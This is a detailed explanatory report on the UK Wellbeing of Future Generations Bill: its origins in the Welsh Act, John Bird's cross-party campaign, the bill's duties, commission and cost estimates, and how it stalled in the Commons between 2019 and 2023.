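# The UK Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill and Westminster's response to it

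## Where the bill came from and who backed it

The Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill was a proposed UK law that would have required ministers and other public bodies to consider the interests of people not yet born when setting policies and budgets. It would also have created an official to check that they did. John Bird, the founder of the Big Issue, a magazine sold on the street by homeless and other poor people, first brought the bill to Parliament in 2019 and reintroduced it several times, but it has not become law. The version that went furthest passed the House of Lords in February 2022 but did not pass the Commons before the parliamentary session ended, according to Parallel Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL] 2021-22*, a page on a site that republishes parliamentary records. A later version, from 2022-23, is also no longer before Parliament.

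A private member's bill is one that an MP or peer brings without acting for the government. It goes through the same stages in both Houses as any other public bill, but very few become law without government support, as The Big Issue's own explainer, *What is the Future Generations Bill?*, acknowledged. If the bill has not passed by the end of the parliamentary session, which usually lasts about a year, it falls and its sponsor has to start again. Bird has sat in the Lords since 2015 as a crossbencher, a peer who belongs to no party group. That made it easier for him to recruit supporters from every party, but he had no party organisation behind him. He also needed an MP to take the bill up in the Commons.

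### The Welsh model

Bird told peers at the bill's last Lords stage that it "started very much as an imitation" of the Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL] Debate* (2022). The Welsh Act rests on the sustainable development principle that public bodies should meet the needs of the present without compromising the ability of future generations to meet theirs. Bird's bill called this the future generations principle. The Act also names seven national goals, which Lord Wigley, a Plaid Cymru peer, listed in a Lords speech reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Policy-making* (2019): a Wales that is prosperous, resilient, healthier, more equal and globally responsible, with cohesive communities and with a vibrant culture and a thriving Welsh language. The Act defines "resilient" in ecological terms, as having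 a biodiverse natural environment and the capacity to adapt to change.

Welsh ministers, councils, health boards and other public bodies must each set objectives that contribute to the goals. They must balance short-term and long-term needs, try to prevent problems, check that their objectives do not undermine those of other bodies, collaborate, and involve the public. A Future Generations Commissioner advises them and makes recommendations. Public bodies must take all reasonable steps to follow those recommendations, but the commissioner cannot force them to comply. Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, served from 2016 to 2023 and became one of Bird's most persistent allies. The office is still running and published its *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* in July 2026.

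### From homelessness to prevention

Bird set out his reasons on 20 June 2019, when he opened a Lords debate on protecting the interests of future generations in policy-making. The motion asked peers only to "take note" of the case, which let the House discuss it without making a decision. His speech, which Parallel Parliament (2019) carries in full, began with his own career. He had spent years on what he called emergency responses, getting people away from shoplifting, prostitution and aggressive begging, and then off the streets. After ten years of the Big Issue, he was "kind of sick of continuously mending broken clocks" and wanted to stop the clocks breaking.

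That led Bird to a rough method for sorting social programmes, which he called PECC (prevention, emergency, coping and cure). He said about 80% of the money spent on social intervention goes on emergencies. He also told peers that about 70% of Parliament's time, effort and resources goes on poverty, which he said affects 20% to 22% of adults and 33% of children. Bird said the 70% figure was not his own, and he named no source for either the 70% or the 80%, so both are weak evidence of how public money is spent. His argument depends only on the looser claim that government spends far more on crises than on preventing them.

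Bird also explained why a man who had started in poverty now talked about climate change and the future. Unless government dealt with causes earlier, he said, the streets would go on filling with needy people. He was thinking mostly of fairly near generations, and later spoke of wanting to "prevent creating the next generation of Big Issue vendors". Some of his allies backed the bill because they were concerned about catastrophes that could threaten humanity as a whole, so it had to serve both purposes.

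After the 2016 Brexit referendum, Welsh politicians, expecting to lose European money, took an interest in PECC as a way to direct spending towards getting people out of poverty. Bird in turn learned of the new Welsh law, which seemed to him to answer every question he had about prevention. "All I needed to do was turn the UK Welsh," he told the Lords, in a speech he ended by promising a private member's bill. By then he had worked with Howe for about a year and had given her office's first annual lecture in Cardiff, as The Big Issue's *Lord John Bird launches bid to create a new Future Generations Act* recounts.

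The response was warm, though not everyone took up the proposal itself. Lord Crisp, a fellow crossbencher, supported a UK equivalent of the Welsh model. The Bishop of Oxford hoped that Bird's proposals would "attract support across the whole House" (extract in Church in Parliament, *Bishop of Oxford on future generations climate change and technology policies*, 2019). Wigley also backed Bird, while admitting that critics had called the Welsh Act bureaucratic and toothless. Baroness Jenkin, a Conservative who had sat on a Lords committee on fairness between generations, agreed that the young faced worsening prospects. She called for apprenticeships, housing, jobs and an affordable plan for net zero, but did not mention a new Act. Many Conservatives later took much the same position.

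### Today for Tomorrow

The Big Issue and Bird's parliamentary office ran the campaign for the bill, called Today for Tomorrow. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development, a small charity concerned with how democracies handle long-term problems, helped draft the bill and sat on the campaign's advisory group, according to the charity's *#TODAYFORTOMORROW* (2022). Early supporters listed in The Big Issue's *The Future Generations Bill has been introduced to the House of Lords* included the Labour peer Lord Adonis, the think tank IPPR and the Intergenerational Foundation, which campaigns on fairness between age groups. The campaign later set up an unofficial Future Generations Commission to promote the bill's principles, with one expert and one young person from each of the four UK nations.

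The campaign's first big effort was a pledge for candidates at the December 2019 general election. Each candidate promised, if elected, "to use my voice, and my vote" for three things: acting early to prevent problems, respecting the needs of future generations, and backing the Future Generations Bill (The Big Issue, 2019). More than 600 candidates eventually signed. By February 2020 the campaign counted 72 sitting MPs among its signatories, about one in nine members of the Commons.

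The pledge was nominally a promise to vote for the bill, but it committed signatories to little. A campaign pledge has no legal force, and this one described the bill only as "delivering a new, sustainable vision for the nation", without mentioning a commissioner, impact assessments or any new duty on ministers. An MP could sign in good faith and later object to all of those provisions. Signing also did not oblige a party leader to give the bill government time, which a private member's bill usually needs.

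The support of Boris Johnson, then prime minister, shows how loose the commitment was. The Big Issue reported him as a signatory, but his statement, quoted in its *Boris Johnson has given our Future Generations Pledge his backing*, did not mention the bill. He applauded the magazine "for raising these critical issues", then turned to net zero, jobs, housing and getting Brexit done. Judging by the statements in the magazine's *All of the major political leaders support our Future Generations Pledge*, other leaders also mostly promoted their own manifestos. Labour's Jeremy Corbyn said he was proud to back the pledge. Nicola Sturgeon, Scotland's first minister, did mention the bill, and pointed out that many of the areas it covered were matters for the Scottish Parliament.

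The party balance was a bigger problem. When about 350 candidates had signed, the magazine counted five from Johnson's party, including Johnson, alongside two Scottish Conservatives. Labour had about a hundred. The Conservatives then won a large majority, so most of the pledge's support came from people who would have no say over the government's timetable.

In January 2021 the campaign next held a "Wellbeing Week" of short online meetings between MPs and the bill's youth ambassadors, aged 15 to 25. Sixty-six MPs from eight parties took part, according to the *APPG for Future Generations Impact report* (Brian and Hilton, 2021), and 16 parliamentarians then signed a letter asking the prime minister to introduce such a bill himself. At least one MP, Labour's Clive Lewis, pledged to support the bill after his meeting with activists, some of them from his own constituency.

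The campaign also commissioned opinion research from Portland Communications, a public relations firm, which surveyed 1,000 members of the public and 500 "political proxies" online in July 2020 and ran four focus groups. The campaign published the results almost a year later as *Facing Our Future*. *Pressure mounts on UK Government to follow Welsh Government* (2021), a press release from the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, gives the fullest account. It reports that 69% of the public wanted the government to do more to plan and prepare for long-term threats, rising to 73% in swing constituencies, and that 62% wanted ministers to be more accountable.

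These numbers are often cited as evidence of public support for the bill, but they do not measure it. None of the published figures concerns a commissioner or a legal duty, and few people would say they want less planning for long-term threats, especially in the first summer of the Covid-19 pandemic. The release gives percentages without the questions that produced them. According to the release, the research sought to establish how "politically expedient" such a bill would be for the Conservative government. The Big Issue's *Two-thirds of UK voters want more long-term thinking from politicians* presented the findings as a way to win over voters in formerly Labour seats.

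### The parliamentary group and the Cambridge centre

Inside Parliament, the campaign relied on the All-Party Parliamentary Group (APPG) for Future Generations, an informal cross-party group of MPs and peers with no formal powers. Cambridge students set it up in October 2017 with support from the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies threats to humanity's survival. They were following a recommendation in the paper *Representation of future generations in United Kingdom policy-making*. The bill drew on the same research, according to the centre, which named the paper when it republished Geraghty's *Future Generations Bill is “the start of a movement”* (2020), the magazine's account of the February 2020 launch.

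Students and volunteers ran the group until March 2019, when paid staff took over. Bird co-chaired it with the Labour MP Bambos Charalambous, and in February 2020 the group formally endorsed Bird's campaign. Membership rose from 80 parliamentarians in June 2020 to 108 in June 2021, including 38 from Labour, 29 Conservatives and 19 crossbenchers. Joining an APPG commits a member to nothing, and Brian and Hilton, who worked for the group, counted only seven MPs as highly engaged.

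Over those 13 months the secretariat cost about £63,500 and employed the equivalent of 1.7 full-time staff, with grants from two charitable funders, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Brian and Hilton describe the group as a source of non-partisan support for parliamentarians rather than a lobby, but they estimate that a quarter of staff time went on the Today for Tomorrow campaign. The staff helped to redraft the bill to appeal more to a Conservative Parliament, and they introduced the campaign's manager to Simon Fell, the Conservative MP who would take it into the Commons. Brian and Hilton call private members' bills "mostly campaigning devices" and advise the group to concentrate less on the bill in its current form and to look for smaller changes in the same direction.

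### Support by party

The Greens were the first party to commit themselves. The Green peer Baroness Jones presented the original bill in the Lords on Bird's behalf, and Caroline Lucas, then the party's only MP, sponsored the second attempt in the Commons. According to passages quoted in The Big Issue, the party's 2019 manifesto promised a Future Generations Act "for England, modelled on the current Act for Wales", and a Minister for Future Generations. The accompanying list of planned legislation (Green Party, 2019) described a Future Generations Bill covering public bodies "including the UK government", which is closer to Bird's draft.

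Labour's 2019 manifesto also proposed a Future Generations Well-being Act, but it was quite different. The Big Issue's *Jeremy Corbyn is putting Future Generations at the Labour manifesto's heart* describes a measure to write health aims into all policies and place a new duty on NHS agencies. Jonathan Ashworth, the shadow health secretary, had announced it that summer as part of a plan to reduce health inequalities, in a speech published by the Fabian Society (Ashworth, 2019). It would have applied to health services and public bodies in England, whereas Bird's bill had a UK-wide guardian and covered every department, so it would be a stretch to count the manifesto commitment as an endorsement of his bill. Some Labour politicians went further than the manifesto, including Charalambous, Lewis and, in the Lords, Adonis and Lord Watson.

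Fell was the most useful recruit because he sat on the government's side, as MP for Barrow and Furness, which the Conservatives won in 2019. He argued that the bill would bolster two of the government's own aims, net zero and "levelling up", its programme for narrowing the gaps between regions. Wera Hobhouse spoke for the bill from the Liberal Democrat benches. Philippa Whitford of the SNP, who had signed the pledge, took the idea to her party, whose conference voted in November 2020 for similar legislation in Scotland. Support in the Lords was broad. By Brian and Hilton's count, only three peers spoke against the bill in the main debate of June 2021.

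### Campaigning since 2022

Other people continued to call for a UK Act after Bird's bill stalled. Shortly before the July 2024 general election, Howe, by then out of office, urged the parties to commit to one. Her article *Politicians are failing our children and our children's children* says that Bird "has previously campaigned" for a bill, and it bases its case on the 4.2 million children then living in poverty. Howe could also point to a recent report from the Commons Liaison Committee, made up of select committee chairs, which wanted new mechanisms in Parliament and government to protect future generations.

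Ella's Kitchen, a baby-food company, started a petition for a Future Generations Act that June, and nearly 14,000 people signed it. Campaigners took it to Downing Street with the Labour MP Sharon Hodgson, who said she supported such an Act (Natural Products Online, *14,000-Strong petition delivered to Downing Street to secure future generations’ well-being*). Labour was in government by then, but Hodgson was a backbencher, so her support committed no minister. The Big Issue has since run a petition for a different measure, a "Poverty Zero" law.

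In 2025 the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development handed its work to the School of International Futures, which promotes long-term planning. The newest proposal from that source is more modest than Bird's. *Why long-term national strategy is mission-critical for British democracy* (Davies-Tyrie, Singh and Zuzarte Tully, March 2026) calls for a Parliamentary Committee for the Future, as does King's College London's *The case for reform is stronger than ever*. Bird's bill also included such a committee, among many other provisions. Parliament could set one up without passing an Act or giving ministers any new duties.

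## What the bill would have required

On 20 May 2021, Bird introduced the version of the bill that later passed the Lords. UK Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]* has 44 clauses and two schedules. Bird (2021), in *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL] Explanatory Notes*, explained it clause by clause for other peers. Such notes have no legal force, and in a few places Bird's do not quite match the bill he introduced.

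Most of the duties would fall on "public bodies", which clause 4 defines broadly to cover anyone who carries out public administration. The term can also include private firms doing public work, such as a company that runs government properties, an example given in Bird's notes. The bill extends to the whole UK but leaves out functions that belong to the devolved governments, so hospitals in Scotland and schools in Wales would not have to comply. As printed, that limit applies only to bodies under another body's control, not to public administration in general, which looks like a drafting slip.

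### Goals and objectives

The bill left the choice of wellbeing goals to the Secretary of State, who would first have to hold a "national conversation" about them, with particular attention to children and young people from different backgrounds. The minister would appoint a separate body to organise this consultation and report on the goals it recommended. The consultation had to finish within nine months of the Act coming into force. The minister would then set the goals in regulations, subject to a vote in both Houses, and review them every five years through another consultation. Clause 5 does not oblige the minister to adopt the recommended goals and sets no deadline for the regulations.

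Each public body would also have to publish its own wellbeing objectives, designed to "maximise its contribution" to every one of the national goals, and clause 6 would require it to meet them. This is stricter than the Welsh Act's duty to take all reasonable steps towards objectives, and stricter than Bird's notes suggest, since they describe the UK duty as one to "take action". However, each body would choose its objectives and the date by which it expected to reach them, so a cautious one could protect itself by setting easy objectives.

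A body would have to take account of the considerations listed in clause 7 when meeting its objectives. Most match those in the Welsh Act, but Bird's bill added long-term planning and the management of emerging risks.

The bill's timetable does not quite work. Public bodies other than government departments had to publish their objectives by the start of the first financial year after the Act came into force. If it came into force in October, their deadline would be the following April, but the consultation on the goals could run until July, so they would be writing objectives for goals that did not yet exist. Departments had until six months after the next general election or change of prime minister, which might be years away, and would have to publish objectives again after every later election or change. In 2022, when the UK changed prime minister twice in two months, each department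 would have had two overlapping deadlines.

### Impact assessments and preventative spending

Clause 11 would have required any public body proposing a change in spending, tax or policy to publish either a future generations impact assessment or its reasons for not needing one. The assessment had to consider the likely effects on all future generations, including at least the next 25 years, and conclude whether the proposal would affect the body's wellbeing objectives. If the effect was harmful, the body also had to publish a statement of how it would mitigate the harm. Changes made for defence or national security were exempt.

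The clause sets no minimum size for a proposal, so even a small change to a grant scheme would need a published statement. It also measures harm against objectives the body sets for itself. A policy could do lasting damage in an area none of those objectives covered and still be assessed as having no adverse impact. The duty to contribute to every national goal would limit that risk, but goals as broad as the Welsh ones leave bodies a lot of choice over their objectives.

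Clause 17 addressed Bird's older complaint that government spends too much on emergencies. Each public body would have had to publish a draft budget every year showing how much of its spending was preventative, using three categories. "Prevention" creates social conditions that reduce risks to future generations. "Present and future spending" tackles an existing problem to stop it getting worse. "Acute spending" manages the effects of a problem but is unlikely to stop it getting worse. In homelessness policy, examples might be building affordable homes, helping tenants with rent arrears and running night shelters, respectively.

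A body whose proportion of preventative spending had not risen would have had to explain why, though the bill did not require an increase. The Treasury would have had to publish a similar justification for its own allocations. Oddly, the clause lists acute spending as a category of preventative spending. The bill does not make clear whether acute services such as night shelters would count towards the total. If they did, the proportion would be a poor measure of prevention.

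### Forecasts and scrutiny

The bill would have required the Secretary of State to publish a futures and forecasting report within a year of each general election. The report would describe long-term trends in the country's wellbeing and assess risks over at least the next 25 years, including "high-impact, low-probability risks", global risks and risks that might emerge later. It would also set out each department's plans to prevent, manage and prepare for those risks. The Secretary of State would have to take account of the views of 11- to 25-year-olds and of the main UK and UN climate advisers, and could leave material out of the report for national security reasons.

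This part of the bill was closest to the concerns of the Cambridge researchers. Bird presented it as a way to prepare for existential risk, and pointed out that the government's National Risk Register then looked only two years ahead. According to his notes, appointing a new prime minister would also trigger the report, but clause 16 mentions only elections. The barrister Gethin Thomas (2020), in *Back to the Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill*, described an earlier draft with both triggers, so the notes may have kept a line from that draft.

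The bill would have given two existing watchdogs new roles. The Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the National Audit Office, could examine whether public bodies had followed the future generations principle in setting and pursuing their objectives, and would report to Parliament every five years. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which produces the official public finance forecasts, would assess whether the country was reaching its milestones on national indicators, which the Secretary of State would choose to measure progress towards the goals. The OBR would also advise the Treasury on risks to future generations and estimate the likelihood of "total economic collapse". Bird's notes suggest doing this by "superforecasting" 25 years or more ahead. This is ambitious because the research behind the term mostly tested forecasts of events within about a year.

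A joint committee of six MPs and six peers could have examined bills for their long-term effects, proposed amendments and held inquiries. In a PoliticsHome article about the 2020 version, Bird said Finland had inspired the idea. Thomas thought the likely model was the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which checks every government bill against human rights law. Like that committee, Bird's would have had no power to stop a bill.

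After consulting the leaders of the devolved governments, the prime minister would also choose one existing minister in each department to promote the future generations principle. These ministers could advise colleagues, encourage good practice and monitor their department's objectives, but the bill gave them no power to overrule anyone.

### The Commission and the courts

The Future Generations Commission would have been the official guardian of people not yet born. Clause 24 describes it only as "a group of individuals" and doesn't fix their number or require any expertise. Bird's notes describe an expert from each of the four UK countries and a young person from each devolved country, but the prime minister would not have had to follow them. Members would have served for seven years, longer than a full Parliament. The prime minister would have appointed them after consulting the devolved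 leaders, and both Houses and the relevant parliamentary committees would have had to approve the candidates. A citizens' panel of at least 50 people, reflecting the make-up of the UK population, would have advised the commission.

The Commission would be legally separate from the government but funded by it, even though it might have to take the government to court. The Secretary of State would decide how much to pay the Commission and approve the size of its staff, and could dismiss a member as unfit.

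Its first power was to review how well a public body was meeting its wellbeing duties and to recommend changes. Under clause 29, the body had to take "all reasonable steps" to follow a recommendation, unless it was satisfied that it had good reason not to or decided on an alternative course of action. In every case it had to publish its response, and if it declined to follow the recommendation, it had to give its reasons.

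If the Commission suspected that a body had failed to do that, it could investigate. Anyone could also ask it to investigate a failure to set or meet wellbeing objectives. The Commission could demand documents and evidence, and a body that withheld them without reasonable excuse would commit an offence. If it found a breach, it could ask the High Court, or the Court of Session in Scotland, to order the body to comply with the Commission's recommendations.

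Clause 32 would also let "a person" sue over a breach, or a proposed breach, without showing a personal stake. They would have a year to do so, compared with three months for judicial review, the usual way of challenging a public body's decision. Thomas called this right to sue the key difference from the Welsh Act. The court could grant any remedy it considered just, and could impose a fine payable to the Commission. The Secretary of State would set the level of the fine in regulations.

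These powers covered only the duties in clause 6, on wellbeing objectives, and clause 29, on the Commission's recommendations. Nobody could use clause 32 to sue a department just for failing to publish an impact assessment, though ordinary judicial review would presumably still be available. It is unclear how well judges could enforce duties this broad. Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, a former Lord Chief Justice, warned that the Welsh duties might not be specific enough, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL] Debate* (2021).

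Schedule 2 exempts the intelligence services from investigation by the Commission into whether they have acted in line with the wellbeing goals or the future generations principle. It does not release them from the duties themselves, and nothing in clause 32 prevents a member of the public from suing them.

### An invented example

Suppose the Department of Health and Social Care spends £40 million a year on a programme in England for people at high risk of type 2 diabetes. The programme and all the figures here are invented. The department wants to close the programme and spend the money on hospital waiting lists. One of the national goals is a healthier population, and the department has set an objective to reduce new cases of preventable illness by 2035.

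The department must first publish an impact assessment or explain why it doesn't need one, which would be hard to do in this case. In the assessment, the department concludes that closing the programme will lead to thousands more cases of diabetes over 25 years and will harm the department's objective. It therefore publishes a mitigation statement promising a free app with advice on diet. The app is a poor substitute, but clause 11 sets no standard for mitigation and does not stop the department from closing the programme, as long as it has considered the assessment. If its next budget report shows a smaller share of preventative spending, the department will have to explain why. The joint committee can hold an inquiry, but the closure needs no legislation, so the committee has no bill to amend.

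The Commission then reviews the department and recommends reopening the programme. The department can still lawfully refuse. It publishes a response arguing that waiting lists are more urgent and that the app is its alternative course of action. Clause 29 allows either answer, and the department itself has to be "satisfied" that its reason is good. A court would probably step in only if the reason was plainly unreasonable.

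If the department instead ignores the recommendation, the Commission investigates after six months, gives the department at least 28 days to comment on a draft report, and finds a breach of clause 29. It then applies to the High Court, which can order the department to follow the recommendation and reopen the programme. The judge can take the Commission's findings into account but does not have to accept them.

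A patients' charity could sue within a year of the decision, without waiting for the Commission. It would argue that the closure breaches the department's duty to meet its own objective. This claim is more dangerous for the department because clause 6 does not excuse a breach made for good reasons. But the claim would be hard to prove years before the 2035 target, when the department could point to its other work on prevention.

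The two duties could also conflict. If the Commission investigated a department and found that it had breached clause 6, clause 31 would let the Commission seek an order requiring the department to follow its recommendations, including any that the department had properly declined under clause 29. The bill does not make clear which clause should prevail.

### What Bird expected it to cost

Bird's notes give estimates for the new institutions, mostly borrowed from the costs of similar ones.

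| Item | Estimate | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Future Generations Commission | About £2 million a year | Budget of the Social Mobility Commission |
| Joint committee | £486,000 a year | Commons estimate for a proposed committee on lobbying |
| Citizens' panel | £66,000 to £107,500 | Typical cost of a 50-person citizens' assembly |
| Consultation on the goals | Up to £40,000 | A 2018 investigation by The Times into public consultations |
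| Extra work for departments, other public bodies and the OBR | No estimate | |

The estimates add up to about £2.6 million in the first year, which is probably too low even for the items they cover. The Welsh commissioner's office received £1.48 million in 2018-19 and, according to Thomas, the Welsh Act covered 44 public bodies. The UK Commission would have had to monitor every government department and many other bodies on a budget not much larger. The figure for the citizens' panel is based on the cost of a single assembly, but the panel would have been permanent and met for at least eight days a year.

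Bird gave no figure for what the wellbeing duty would cost departments and other public bodies, writing that it would vary depending on whether they could manage with their existing staff. This was probably the bill's largest direct cost, because every public body would have had to write objectives, annual reports and preventative spending reports, as well as an assessment or statement for each change of policy. Bird left the OBR's extra funding and any money for the new ministerial role to the government's discretion. He expected the bill to reduce government costs in the long run by encouraging prevention, but did not estimate the savings.

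### How the versions differed

The first version, UK Parliament's *Well-being of Future Generations Bill [HL]* (2019), already included wellbeing objectives, impact assessments, preventative spending reports and a joint committee. It provided for a single Commissioner to "advise, assist and oversee" public bodies. According to Thomas, it also defined the wellbeing goals in its own text.

The January 2020 version, UK Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]* (2020), kept the single Commissioner but reached further into the private sector. Public bodies would have had to pursue wellbeing through their contracts for public services. Companies above a certain size would have had to report on how their core activities affected the wellbeing goals. The version Caroline Lucas presented in the Commons that March had the same official description of its purpose (UK Parliament, 2020).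 By then the bill had replaced the defined goals with a consultation, which would have ended in a citizens' assembly to recommend the final list.

In 2021 Bird replaced the Commissioner with a Commission and dropped the duties on companies and contracts. Dropping those duties fits Brian and Hilton's account that the redraft was meant to appeal to a Conservative Parliament. Bird kept the consultation on the goals but removed the citizens' assembly from it. He also merged the 2020 draft's separate documents on future trends and national risks into the single futures and forecasting report, and spelled out what the joint committee would do, which the 2020 draft had not. The new text kept the 2020 draft's right for any person to sue.

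The bill Bird introduced in July 2022, UK Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]*, differs from the 2021 version only in the year in its short title. Clause 19 still refers to the "Wellbeing of Future Generations Act 2021", and clause 9 still relies on the Fixed-term Parliaments Act, which Parliament had repealed that March. Bird (2022), in *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL] Explanatory Notes*, also repeated the previous year's cost estimates, which included no figure for departments.

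## How the bill moved through Parliament and where it stopped

Bird's bill passed the Lords once and then ran out of time in the Commons, as most private members' bills do. MPs never voted it down. The rules on when MPs can debate such bills explain much of what happened to it.

### The Friday queue

At the start of each session, backbench MPs can enter a ballot, and the 20 drawn get priority in the time set aside for private members' bills. That time is 13 Fridays, or about 65 hours, according to *Private Members' Bills* (2019), a guide by the Hansard Society, a charity that studies Parliament. The first seven Fridays are for the second readings of ballot bills, when MPs first debate a bill's general principles. On the other six, the bills that have progressed furthest go first. MPs who are not drawn can still introduce bills, but these are usually too far down the list to be debated.

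Debates on these bills have no timetable, so only the first bill on each Friday's list is certain to be debated. Opponents can keep talking until 2.30pm, when debate stops. Supporters need 100 votes to cut them off, on a day when most MPs are in their constituencies. After 2.30pm the clerk reads out the titles of the bills the House did not reach. Each can still pass its second reading without debate, but a single MP can stop it by shouting "object". The objection often comes from the government. The sponsor then has to name another Friday.

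The sitting of 18 March 2022 shows how this works. Only 40 MPs voted in the day's first division, according to the House of Commons' *Votes and Proceedings* (2022), the official record of decisions. That was fewer than half the number needed to cut off a debate. When the House came to the undebated bills, the deputy speaker, Nigel Evans, warned MPs that "we are going to take this next part very slowly", according to Parallel Parliament's *Friday 18th March 2022* (2022). MPs then objected to 54 bills, one after another, including those on conversion therapy, hunting trophies and wet wipes. All 54 went back in the queue for 6 May.

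Two of the bills had already passed the Lords but still did not advance. Labour's Maria Eagle complained that the government had objected eight times to her bill to help families bereaved by public disasters, although the Conservatives had promised something similar in their 2017 manifesto. Evans could only suggest that she ask for a meeting with the minister.

The Lords also holds a ballot, but it sets no fixed number of Fridays for private members' bills, and peers don't generally talk them out. Peers also rarely vote on these bills at second reading, so passing the Lords is weaker evidence of support than it sounds. A bill that passes then needs an MP to adopt it in the Commons. It often arrives late in the session and has to wait behind bills that started there, as the Hansard Society explains in a companion guide.

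A bill can get past these obstacles with government support. The Conservative MP Christopher Chope blocked a bill on upskirting in 2018 and one on female genital mutilation in 2019. Ministers adopted both as government bills so they could become law quickly.

### The first attempts, 2019 to 2021

Bird and his allies introduced six bills over four sessions.

| Introduced | House and sponsor | Furthest stage | When it fell |
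|---|---|---|---|
| 21 October 2019 | Lords, Bird | First reading | Before the December 2019 election |
| 8 January 2020 | Lords, Bird | Second reading | End of session, April 2021 |
| March 2020 | Commons, Caroline Lucas | First reading | End of session, April 2021 |
| 20 May 2021 | Lords, Bird | Passed the Lords; first reading in the Commons | End of session, April 2022 |
| 21 June 2021 | Commons, Simon Fell | First reading | End of session, April 2022 |
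| 8 July 2022 | Lords, Bird | First reading | End of session, October 2023 |

Baroness Jones of Moulsecoomb introduced the first version on Bird's behalf, though UK Parliament lists him as its sponsor. This was the bill's first reading, a formality without debate. About two weeks later, Parliament dissolved for the general election, which ended this bill and all other unfinished ones.

Bird introduced the second version himself in January 2020, asking peers to "forgive my prolixity as I set off on this journey", as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]* (2020). Peers gave it a second reading that March, the same month Lucas brought her bill to the Commons under the ten-minute rule. The rule lets an MP make a short speech for a proposal at a busy time of day and lets one opponent reply. The bill then joins the queue for debate on a Friday. MPs mostly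 use the procedure to draw attention to an issue, since few of these bills become law.

The session went on for another 13 months, much of it under Covid-19 restrictions, but neither bill got any further. Both fell when the session ended in April 2021.

### Through the Lords, 2021 to 2022

In the next session, Bird's bill came first in the Lords ballot, which gave it an early start. He may have come first before, since the minister Lord True congratulated him on "getting first place once more", as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]* (2021). Bird introduced the bill on 20 May 2021, nine days after the session opened.

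A month later Fell presented a parallel bill in the Commons. He used a presentation bill, the simplest route open to an MP, which involves no speech or debate. This put the proposal in the Commons queue long before Bird's own bill could arrive, but behind the ballot bills.

Thirty-six peers spoke at the second reading on 25 June, in a debate of more than two hours. Most welcomed the bill, but several wanted to look at it more closely or change it. Lord Mackay of Clashfern, a Conservative former Lord Chancellor, supported it but could not quite see how it would help anyone plan for the unexpected. He wanted the Lords to consider the proposed system carefully in committee, the stage at which peers examine a bill clause by clause. Baroness Garden, a Liberal Democrat, feared that a Commission appointed by the prime minister would become party political. Lord Moynihan, a Conservative, wanted the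 bill itself to set out the wellbeing goals once the public consultation had finished. True said the government could not support the bill's mechanism, but he too looked forward to discussing it in committee.

That discussion never took place. On 10 November Bird told the House that nobody had tabled an amendment or asked to speak, and peers agreed to skip the committee stage. This removed one possible source of delay, but the Lords never examined the text line by line. The bill went to the Commons with drafting problems uncorrected, such as the deadline for objectives that could fall before the national goals existed.

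Ministers who disliked the bill had little reason to amend it in the Lords when they could let it run out of time in the Commons, so the lack of amendments does not show that Bird had won over his critics.

The Lords passed the bill on 4 February 2022 without a vote. Bird thanked the peers who had told him the bill must reach the Commons and not end up "in the long grass" for lack of government time. He said some government departments were "very much for" the idea, without naming them. Labour's Lord Watson hoped a positive response from the minister would send the bill to the Commons "with a fair wind behind it".

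By then the bill had spent eight and a half months in the Lords without being amended. Nearly five of those months fell between second reading and the decision to skip committee, and almost three more passed before the final stage. A peer has to agree the dates for each stage with the government's whips, who manage its business in the House. This gave the government some influence over the pace, but it does not show that the whips deliberately slowed the bill.

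### Where it stopped in the Commons

After the Lords vote, The Big Issue said the bill was "more than halfway through its journey into law". That was a fair count of the stages, but the session had less than three months left, and the Commons had almost used up the Fridays set aside for private members' bills.

The bill had its first reading in the Commons on 8 February, where Fell sponsored it. According to the House of Commons' *Votes and Proceedings* (2022) for that day, its second reading was due on 18 March. That was the 13th and last Friday for private members' bills that session, and MPs objected to 54 of them that day. Second readings came last in the order of business, after bills returning from the Lords and those waiting to finish their later stages, so Bird's bill had almost no chance of a debate.

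Even if the bill had passed its second reading that afternoon, there were no Fridays left for its committee stage, report stage or third reading. Because it created a publicly funded Commission, it would almost certainly also have needed a money resolution, a separate motion to authorise the spending that only the government can propose. By the time the bill reached the Commons, it could realistically become law only if ministers moved that motion and gave the bill some of the government's parliamentary time.

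Neither Bird's bill nor Fell's came up on 18 March, so nobody objected to Bird's. Its second reading had been moved to 6 May, probably before the sitting began. The House of Commons record shows that at least three other bills, including one on microchips for pets, were moved in the same way in advance.

The new date was a placeholder. MPs can put a bill down for a Friday on which the House is not due to sit, which keeps it on the list without giving it any time for debate. On 28 April the Leader of the House of Lords announced the prorogation of Parliament until 10 May, as Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 28th April 2022* (2022) records. Prorogation ends a session, so Bird's bill fell eight days before its scheduled second reading.

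UK Parliament's *2nd prorogation of the 58th Parliament* shows that Parliament was prorogued from 28 April to 9 May, so MPs could not have debated the bill on 6 May. Parallel Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL] 2021-22* (2021) lists a Commons second reading on that date as the bill's last event, which could suggest that they did.

Fell's own bill made no progress, though how it stopped is slightly less clear. The timeline in Parallel Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations (No. 2) Bill 2021-22* (2021) ends with a second reading listed for 10 December 2021 but does not show whether the House reached it. An MP may have objected that day, or the date may have passed without anyone reading out the title.

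### No successor since 2022

Bird introduced the bill again on 8 July 2022, almost two months into the new session, compared with nine days in 2021. Ballot bills are introduced first in the Lords, so the later date suggests that he did less well in the draw. Parallel Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]* lists only the first reading, and the bill fell without a second reading when the session ended in October 2023.

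There appears to have been no successor bill in either House between then and December 2026. A new one would face the same queue. In June 2026 the Commons again set aside 13 Fridays for private members' bills, the last of them on 19 March 2027, according to Parallel Parliament's *Monday 8th June 2026* (2026). Seven of those Fridays remain, and on six of them bills already well advanced will go first.

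### A Committee for the Future

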